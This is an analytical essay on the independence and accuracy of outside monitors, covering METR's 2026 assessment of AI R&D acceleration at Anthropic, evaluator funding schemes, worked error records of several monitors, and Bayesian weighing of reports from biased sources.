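In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The work would have taken one person about 28 weeks, which is a lot for an outside evaluation but not much time to understand a whole company.

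METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

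METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

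The arrangement does well on editorial control. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR also used its freedom to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

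The disagreement is some evidence that METR was not trying to please Anthropic. The headline finding is weaker evidence, because rapid progress is a safety concern but also good news for investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The press reported that finding widely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a simpler comparison than METR's.

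The arrangement's main weakness is redaction. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That right is much broader than the Forum's list of permitted grounds. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which would probably fit the Forum's exception for intellectual property. But under the terms METR accepted, Anthropic could also have removed information that was merely embarrassing.

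METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to tell readers this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

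Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its scientific judgement. If an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, other scientists can tell whether it was careful or too friendly to the company. The November assessment only partly meets this standard, because readers can examine the published benchmark estimates but have to take much of METR's overall judgement on trust.

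METR took no money from Anthropic, but it received free model use, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but METR depended on Anthropic for access.

The clearest case of a problematic tie is an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered no to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the talks on its own page, which Bak-Coleman links to as his source. An auditor in the same position would have had to leave the project. How worrying the tie is depends on what the evaluator did, because it is less troubling if they only cleaned data than if they helped decide the final estimate.

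No outside authority enforced any of these arrangements. METR could tell the public if Anthropic abused its redaction rights, but it couldn't force the company to restore the evidence. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. METR's willingness to criticise its host is encouraging, but a reader can't know whether METR would keep the same access after a much harsher report.

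### Ways of paying that protect independence

Better disclosure doesn't help an evaluator that can't pay its staff unless it pleases someone. Several proposals would change who provides the money or who chooses the evaluator, but each would reduce one kind of pressure and introduce another.

**A pooled company fund.** Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the evaluations AI needs. It proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money raised through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. If five companies contributed equally, one that left in anger would take only a fifth of the money. But the evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole, which might prefer those who see little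 need for regulation. A fund also does little to prevent leniency if each company can still choose its own evaluator, as the Gujarat researchers warned about pollution auditors.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes changing who chooses auditors as well as how they are paid. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. But they might be able to leave the scheme if they disliked the results, and auditors would depend on the clearinghouse for both accreditation and work. Garcia and Siegel Singh also warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politicians.

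A government could make the fee a compulsory levy, so that a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report. Publicly traded American companies already pay a fee that supports the board overseeing their auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Under a levy, evaluators would depend on lawmakers, who can change the rate or decide who may receive the money. Companies would then have a reason to lobby lawmakers instead of pressuring an evaluator directly.

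**Government grants** funded by general taxation need no money from AI companies and can pay for research that benefits everyone. But governments have their own interests in AI, as customers and as rivals of other countries. The cut to Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab shows that a new administration can also end a grant for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A government would find it harder to threaten a monitor's funding if the grant lasted several years and came from more than one government.

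An **endowment** is a sum that an organisation invests, spending only a small part each year. It offers the best protection against worries about funding being renewed, but it is expensive. At a spending rate of 4% a year, matching METR's 2024 revenue would take an endowment of about $341 million. An endowment large enough for a growing evaluator might have to come from someone who became rich through technology, and that person could influence the evaluator for decades by choosing the first trustees. The endowment would probably hold AI shares unless the trustees excluded them. Financial security also reduces accountability, because the evaluator can keep making mistakes without losing its income.

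In a system of licensed verification bodies, a government sets standards and licenses private organisations to check whether companies meet them. The government can enforce the rules by withdrawing a careless evaluator's licence. But if companies choose and pay the licensed body, it again has an incentive to be lenient.

Licensing a monitor does not ensure that it inspects thoroughly enough, as a case from European medical devices shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company authorised to certify such products, had approved the manufacturer's quality system and inspected it for years. The manufacturer paid for the inspections and knew when the inspectors were coming. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010.

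Unannounced inspections and random assignment of evaluators would strengthen a licensing system. But random assignment may be difficult in AI because few organisations have the expertise, and many of them have worked with the same companies. If a licensing authority excluded every evaluator with ties to the company being evaluated, it might have none left to assign.

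## How to check a monitor's record of errors

A monitor can follow every independence rule and still be wrong. Its past claims are the best evidence of how often it is wrong and how it responds when someone finds a mistake. Few monitors publish a full record of their errors, so a reader usually has to compile one.

### Who can hold a monitor to account

Several parties can make a monitor pay for an error, but none of them has much power alone.

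| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Rival analysts | Publish a refutation and damage the monitor's reputation | Can't demand its data or make it withdraw a report |
| Journalists | Publicise an error and obtain leaked documents | May have repeated the claim themselves |
| Funders | Withdraw money or ask for a review | May care more about impact than accuracy |
| The monitor's board | Replace managers, order a review, retract a report | Outsiders can't make it act |
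| Courts | Order damages and the release of documents | Can act only if someone sues, and seldom punish honest mistakes |

Rival analysts do most of the checking. In *Spies in the Public Eye*, Leede (2022) studied 66 people, 44 organisations and 100 publications in nuclear monitoring, and interviewed 13 practitioners from inside and outside government. Leede found that nongovernment analysts have limited intelligence training and review one another's work only informally, which makes them more likely to spread misinformation. Informal review also depends on someone being interested enough to do it, so dramatic claims will probably get more scrutiny than dull ones.

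Courts are a weak check on accuracy. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Many errors, such as a wrong estimate of China's arsenal, also have no obvious victim who could sue.

Intelligence agencies answer to overseers with much stronger powers. An inspector general can demand an agency's documents and question its staff, and the intelligence committees in Congress can issue subpoenas and influence budgets. These overseers can see evidence that no rival analyst would, but they can be slow. In October 2002 US agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004, 16 months after the invasion, that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the main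 judgements.

Secrecy also hides small mistakes from people who could easily correct them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* describes a report on Bolivia's Muslims by the Open Source Center, a US government office that analysed public information. The report called a Sunni association Shia, and the error spread through the government. After the Federation's newsletter published the report without permission, a representative of the association wrote in to correct it. Private monitors have no inspector general, but if they publish their evidence, many more people can check it for mistakes.

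### A procedure for compiling the record

1. List the checkable claims in everything the monitor published over a fixed period, not only in its best-known reports. Separate claims that could have different outcomes, such as "these tunnels exist" and "they contain warheads".
2. Note the date of each claim and how confident the monitor said it was.
3. Find the outcome, preferably from a source that doesn't rely on the monitor. Some claims will have to stay unresolved.
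4. Count false alarms and misses separately. A false alarm is a warning about something that was not so, and a miss is an event the monitor should have caught but didn't.
5. For each error, find out who discovered it, how long it stood, and whether the correction appeared where readers of the original would see it.

It helps to finish the list before looking up any outcomes, because someone who already knows the embarrassing cases will tend to pick those.

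Whether an estimate counts as an error depends on how much confidence the monitor stated in it. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR (2026) stressed in January that this interval should be taken seriously. If better data had raised the estimate to eight hours, the original would have been imprecise but not wrong, and a reader who had recorded only the central figure would have unfairly counted it as an error.

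For claims with a stated probability, the Brier score measures accuracy and confidence together:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the monitor gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of five events, four of which happen, scores 0.16. One who declares all five certain scores 0.20, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

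Simple counts are enough to check a monitor that gives no probabilities. Suppose a monitor issued 20 warnings, of which eight came true, and two more events happened without a warning. Twelve of its 20 warnings (60%) were false alarms, but it missed only two of ten events (20%). It could reduce its share of false alarms just by issuing fewer warnings, but it might then miss more events. Misses are harder to find than false alarms because the monitor published nothing about them, so a reader needs a list of events from another source.

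A short record is weak evidence of a monitor's accuracy. If a monitor has made three checkable claims and all were right, its true error rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 correct claims out of 20, that upper limit falls to about 14%.

### Why warnings are hard to score

A warning that worked can look like a false alarm in a monitor's record. If an evaluator warns that a model could help someone make a weapon and the developer adds safeguards, an attack may never happen.

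Suppose a monitor issues 100 warnings, and 80 of the predicted events would happen if nobody acted on the warnings. Governments act on half the warnings, chosen without regard to which are right, and prevent three-quarters of the events that would otherwise have followed those warnings. Only 50 of the 80 events then occur, so the monitor appears to have been right 50% of the time instead of 80%. Scoring only the 50 warnings that governments ignored would give the correct rate, because 40 of those events occur. In practice, governments probably act on the more convincing warnings, so scoring only the ignored ones would make the monitor look less accurate than it is.

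A better approach is to score the observation behind the warning. An analyst who sees new digging at a North Korean test site may warn that a nuclear test is coming. Diplomacy could prevent the test, but later images can still show whether anyone was digging. A monitor that attributes a failed warning to prevention should be able to name an action someone took that could plausibly have stopped the event.

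Forecasts are also hard to score if the measure changes. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, judged her forecast much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but it had used a new and harder set of tasks. Because her forecast and the November result are not on the same scale, it may never be possible to score the forecast cleanly.

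### The 3,000 warheads

Georgetown University students of Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, spent three years translating hundreds of documents and searching satellite images for tunnels dug by China's missile forces, according to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*. In 2011 they suggested that the tunnels could hide 3,000 nuclear weapons, about ten times the usual estimates. Their sources included blogs, military journals and a fictional television drama, according to Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*.

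Rival analysts responded within days of the study appearing in *The Washington Post* at the end of November. On 3 December, Kristensen (2011) wrote in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that the estimate was wrong by an order of magnitude. On 8 December, Kulacki (2011), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that the study's number was 10 to 15 times most estimates. Kulacki explicitly limited the criticism to warheads and left the tunnels aside.

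Karber's team had relied on Chinese blog posts for the number. Kulacki, one of the critics, traced these to a post on Usenet, an early internet forum, and then to a Hong Kong magazine, according to his colleague Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk (2011). The magazine's 1995 article attributed a figure of 2,350 warheads to China's defence ministry, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Seed Daily's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* reported that Karber maintained the source was an official Chinese document.

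Lewis also asked where China could have got the plutonium. In *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, Zhang used information about China's stocks of weapons material to argue that the country had a few hundred warheads. This is stronger evidence than a disagreement over sources, because a country can't build warheads without the material. Some of the critics worked for groups that favour arms control and might have preferred a low estimate, but anyone could check their physical argument.

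Karber had asked why China would dig so many tunnels for so few weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) had already answered on 26 October that China feared an American first strike and that a large tunnel network would help a small force survive one.

The study should therefore get two scores, one for the tunnels and one for the warhead estimate. China did have the tunnels, although their existence was already well known. The warhead estimate was a false alarm. It is still far too high even after a rapid build-up, as the usual estimate in 2025 was about 600. The refutation was quick but did not undo the publicity. Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China's Hidden Nuclear Tunnels* quoted praise for the students from John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. A monitor's errors are unlikely to appear on its host's news page.

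### Hamilton 68's hidden list

Errors can last much longer if outsiders can't see the data. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched Hamilton 68, a dashboard that tracked about 600 Twitter accounts the group linked to Russian influence operations. The dashboard showed the topics these accounts promoted but did not name the accounts. Journalists often reported the results as the activity of Russian bots.

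In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard. Twitter employees had reconstructed its list of accounts from its requests for data, and privately concluded that many of the accounts belonged to ordinary people in the United States and other Western countries. Only 36 of the 644 accounts had been registered in Russia.

The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as Russian-controlled. Under its published method, the list included people who amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not, and the Alliance said it had tried to correct journalists who called them all bots. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because an account registered in Ohio could still spread Russian propaganda. But a person who merely agreed with Moscow on an issue could also have ended up on the list, and readers couldn't tell how many such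 people it contained.

Twitter's evidence became public more than five years after the dashboard's launch. The company had kept its doubts largely to itself, and Taibbi obtained the emails only after Elon Musk bought Twitter and gave selected journalists access. By then the Alliance had replaced the dashboard with Hamilton 2.0, launched in 2019. The new version tracks accounts that it can openly attribute to governments and their media, so outsiders can check which accounts it includes.

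### Amnesty's report on Ukrainian forces

On 4 August 2022 Amnesty International accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by setting up bases and launching attacks in residential areas. Its researchers had found evidence of this in 19 towns and villages, and of military use at 22 of the 29 schools they visited. Amnesty concluded that these tactics violated the laws of war. It had sent its findings to Ukraine's defence ministry on 29 July, giving it six days to reply.

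The head of Amnesty's Ukrainian office resigned in protest. Amnesty said it regretted the distress it had caused but stood by its findings. It then asked five outside experts in the laws of war to review the work.

*The New York Times* obtained and reported on the review in April 2023. The experts thought Amnesty was right to examine Ukraine's conduct as well as Russia's, but found it didn't have enough evidence for its main legal conclusions. Soldiers can sometimes lawfully fight from a town if they have no workable alternative, so their presence in a school does not by itself prove a violation. The experts also criticised ambiguous wording that could suggest Ukraine was generally to blame for civilians killed by Russian attacks.

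Amnesty went too far in the legal conclusion it drew from what its researchers had seen. Unlike in the tunnel study, the observations themselves were mostly not in dispute. Ordering an outside review was a good response, and rival analysts couldn't have forced Amnesty to do it. But the review did poorly on visibility, because the public learned its result through a leak almost nine months after the original release. One bad release is also weak evidence of how often Amnesty makes such errors across thousands of publications.

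### METR's time horizons

METR keeps a dated log of changes to its time horizons, which makes much of its record easy to compile. To estimate a horizon, it gives a model about 230 tasks and fits a curve:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, which raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

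METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, reducing recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Its log, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, recorded the correction that day. Seventeen days later METR (2026) published a full explanation, along with other choices that could have changed the results. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, was the most sensitive to them:

| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
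|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Assuming success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for noise in human completion times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks available to the public | 7 h 11 min |

Nearly all the difference in the last result came from a few optimisation tasks, a type at which the model is generally strong. The result might also suggest that Anthropic had trained the model on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't. All the alternatives fall inside the model's 95% interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the interval is so wide that almost no result would fall outside it.

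METR (2026) had already changed the numbers in January, in a planned revision that added tasks and moved to new testing software. Most of the new estimates stayed within the earlier intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The trend changed more noticeably. In the revision, horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days instead of every 165.

METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders have checked the method too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon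 trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Most of METR's alternative analyses had lowered them, but counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

By May the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Readers can trust the finding of rapid growth more than any one model's horizon.

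### Errors in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics test, which OpenAI funded, contained far more errors than METR's calculation. On 11 May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, the figure rose to 42%. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*:

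| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

A model loses marks for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. If the key was wrong for all 147 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. The errors would tend to make AI look worse at mathematics than it was. They could also have changed the ranking of models if some models did better than others on the faulty problems.

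Epoch AI corrected the test about a month after its public warning, but the first problems had been in use for roughly 18 months. Keeping nearly all of them private made cheating harder, but it also let few mathematicians look for mistakes. The new version has only 12 public problems, so outsiders still depend largely on Epoch AI's own checks.

OpenAI probably paid for this review, since Epoch AI lists a 2026 audit of the test's data among its engagements with OpenAI. In March 2025, more than a year before the corrected version appeared, Coefficient Giving also granted $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. Like every other developer, OpenAI had a reason to want the errors fixed, since they could lower its models' scores.

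Epoch AI avoided much of this problem in a newer test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test has 68 unsolved problems, and a computer program checks each proof, so there is no answer key to get wrong. The problems and testing code are public. The translations of the problems into the program's language could still contain errors, and Epoch AI was seeking expert review of 18 that AI had written. In the first results, on 1 September, the best of five models solved two of the 68 problems.

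### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It published the model behind the scenario's dates in April 2025 and offered to pay people who found mistakes. In June, the pseudonymous critic titotal argued in a long critique that the model had weak justifications and fitted past data badly. The project replied that the criticisms weren't strong enough to change its overall forecast significantly, then edited the reply to say that they might be.

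With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, revisions to the model moved its median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Correcting the mistakes titotal had identified accounted for nine months of the delay, and most of the rest came from other improvements suggested by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson. The project paid each of them $500 but rejected most of titotal's criticisms, including the objection to assuming that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially.

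New evidence later moved the forecasts in the other direction:

| Date | Milestone | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's horizons, and a lower estimate of the horizon needed |
| August 2026 | Same | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
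| November 2026 | AI that a company would keep over the best human researchers | Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given 50% before 2029; all now expect it in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the April change item by item. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on METR's horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace engineers. These explanations let a reader separate a coding error from a change of opinion or a response to new data.

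The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also reported a large surprise. It used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast would get a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But METR's figures were uncertain, so the outcome is less certain than the score suggests.

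Forecasters elsewhere made the same kind of error, and a forecaster's misses look less damning if nearly everyone missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

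Fixing the 2025 model moved its dates later, and the new dates may turn out to be less accurate than the original ones. The critics would still have been right about the faults, because a model's errors can cancel out and produce a good answer. A fair record would list the coding mistakes as errors in 2025 and leave the forecasts for 2027 unresolved until the end of that year.

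## How far to believe a finding from an interested source

A reader can use a monitor's record of errors to estimate roughly how often it is wrong, and so how far its next report should change their mind. A monitor with a stake in the answer deserves less belief than one without, but its reports usually still contain some information, so a reader should discount them rather than ignore them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the discount.

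### Two monitors and one danger

Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

Odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if its finding is true than if it is false. If a monitor would have published the same report either way, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the reader's belief.

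Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A neutral monitor raises the alarm in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the reader's odds from 0.25 to 2, and so the probability from 20% to 67%. A monitor inclined to raise alarms does so in 95% of cases where the danger is real and 40% of cases where it isn't. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which raises the probability to 37%.

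The same results come from counting 1,000 such cases, of which 200 are real dangers:

| | Neutral monitor | Alarm-inclined monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about real dangers | 160 | 190 |
| False alarms | 80 | 320 |
| **Chance of danger after an alarm** | **67%** | **37%** |
| "No danger" reports that miss a real danger | 40 | 10 |
| Correct "no danger" reports | 720 | 480 |
| **Chance of danger after a "no danger" report** | **5%** | **2%** |

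An alarm from the monitor inclined to raise alarms is weaker evidence, but it still nearly doubles the reader's estimate. Baron (2004), in *Persistent Media Bias*, similarly concluded that rational people are more sceptical of news reports that may be biased and rely on them less.

The last row is less intuitive. A report of no danger should reassure the reader more when it comes from the alarm-inclined monitor than from the neutral one, because a monitor that raises the alarm at the slightest sign rarely fails to report a real danger.

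### Why a biased adviser can be worth consulting

This reassurance explains a result from political science. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) models a decision maker who receives imperfect advice and wants only the best expected outcome. Under certain reasonable conditions, such a person should prefer an adviser who leans toward the option they already favour. The result doesn't depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

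Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. If a hawkish adviser opposes an air strike, for instance, the president has a strong reason to reconsider it.

The two monitors show when this matters. Suppose a regulator can spend $3 million on precautions that would completely prevent the harm. It should take them whenever the expected harm is more than $3 million. The regulator's average cost, including both precautions and harm, depends on how bad the danger would be and which monitor it consults:

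| Harm if the danger is real | No monitor | Neutral monitor | Alarm-inclined monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $1.20 million | $0.96 million | $1.20 million |
| $20 million | $3.00 million | $1.52 million | $1.73 million |
| $100 million | $3.00 million | $3.00 million | $2.53 million |

When the harm would be $100 million, the regulator takes precautions by default. The neutral monitor can't change that decision, because even its "no danger" report leaves a 5% chance of harm, or an expected loss of about $5 million. The alarm-inclined monitor's "no danger" report cuts the expected loss to about $2 million, so the regulator can skip the precautions. When the harm would be only $6 million, the regulator does nothing by default, and only the neutral monitor's alarm is strong enough to change its mind. A biased monitor is therefore most useful to someone who already leans the same way,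 because it can give them a credible reason to decide otherwise.

The disadvantage is that they seldom get one. In this example, the alarm-inclined monitor raises the alarm 51% of the time and the neutral one 24% of the time, so a cautious regulator who listens only to the alarm-inclined one will hear many more warnings. Wing Suen's *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) found that a rational preference for like-minded advisers tends to reinforce people's existing beliefs and can polarise opinion. If information takes money or effort to get, the resulting bias can last forever.

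People also seem to give too little weight to reports that go against the source's bias. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 Americans to guess whether a ball was red or blue after consulting one of two experts. Some experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest always named their favourite. An expert who favoured blue would therefore report red only if the ball was red. Participants should always have followed such a report, but did so only 83% of the time. They also changed their beliefs too much when a report matched the expert's bias. Readers of monitors' reports may likewise give too much weight to an alarm from a group inclined to raise alarms, and too little to its reassurance.

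Calvert's result doesn't justify every kind of bias. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, distinguish distortion, where a source misreports what it found, from filtering, where it selects or summarises. A yes-or-no warning is a form of filtering, since the monitor has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. The best cut-off depends on whether a reader has more to lose from a missed danger or a false alarm. But distortion never leaves readers better informed than an accurate report would.

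Suppose the neutral monitor falsified its results by changing a random third of its "no danger" reports to alarms. It would then raise the alarm in 87% of real cases and 40% of false ones, rates similar to those of the alarm-inclined monitor. An alarm would now raise the reader's belief to only 35%, and a "no danger" report would be no more reassuring than before, still lowering it to 5%, not 2%. A monitor that publishes its measurements with its verdict avoids much of this problem, because readers can apply their own cut-off.

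Readers can benefit from a monitor's surprising reports only if it publishes them, and a monitor that is inclined to raise alarms and has like-minded donors may be reluctant to publish a reassuring one. Announcing a study before knowing the result helps, because readers can then ask what happened if the study never appears.

### When two alarms count as one

Suppose a second alarm-inclined monitor, with the same error rates, also raises the alarm. If the two monitors make their errors independently, the reader can multiply by the likelihood ratio twice:

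0.25 × 2.375 × 2.375 ≈ 1.41

These odds correspond to a probability of about 59%, up from 37% after one alarm. Independence here means that, once we know whether the danger is real, one monitor's report doesn't help us predict the other's.

If the two monitors have the same data, method and outlook, the second will raise the alarm whenever the first does, so its alarm adds nothing and belief stays near 37%. Many cases fall between this complete overlap and full independence. If the second monitor effectively copies the first in half of cases and reaches its own conclusion in the rest, two alarms raise belief to about 45%.

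The difference grows with the number of monitors. Ten independent alarms would make the danger almost certain, while ten alarms from monitors that all share the same errors would still leave a reader's belief in the danger at 37%. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, explains that collecting more reports doesn't solve this because random mistakes average out but a bias common to all the reports does not. Even with unlimited reports, a reader could learn only the sum of the truth and the bias.

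Sources that look separate can share a single origin. The blog posts behind Phillip Karber's estimate of China's warheads, for example, went back to one magazine. Counting the posts as separate confirmations would have made a weak claim look well supported.

A shared funder is a reason to look for this kind of dependence, but doesn't prove it. The funder may have chosen both monitors because they share its outlook, or paid for a dataset that both use. Both may also worry about losing the funder's support. But two monitors with the same funder could study different evidence with different methods, in which case their errors might be largely independent. Findings from monitors with different funders can also be dependent, for instance if both monitors buy images from the same satellite company or one bases its estimate on the other's.

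A reader can learn more by tracing each finding back to its raw data, checking who did the analysis, and finding out whether the monitors have ever disagreed. Frequent disagreement shows that one isn't simply repeating the other. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate monitors would also agree most of the time.

Agreement between two monitors is stronger evidence when they lean in opposite directions. A reassurance-inclined monitor that mirrors the alarm-inclined one would raise the alarm in 60% of real cases and 5% of false ones. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, belief rises to about 88%, compared with 59% for two alarm-inclined monitors. Most of the rise to 88% comes from the reassurance-inclined monitor, whose alarm alone would raise belief to 75%.

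*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) reaches a stronger conclusion about experts who choose their words strategically. Its two experts know the same facts, and each knows that the other is also giving advice. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gains nothing by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extreme. Real monitors often have different information, so a second like-minded monitor can be worth reading, though less so than one with the opposite bias.

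The more biased of two sources can be the better choice. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, whose information may be redundant, and a more biased adviser who knows more. The leader may do better to drop the aligned adviser, because this can keep the better-informed one truthful.

### What makes an interested source credible

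A monitor's circumstances can improve or worsen the error rates, which have been held fixed so far. In *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins (1998) studied when people should believe a speaker who is free to lie. Without outside pressure, a speaker can persuade listeners only if they think the speaker knows something useful and probably shares their interests. Three conditions can substitute for shared interests: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will verify the statement, and visible effort or expense in making it.

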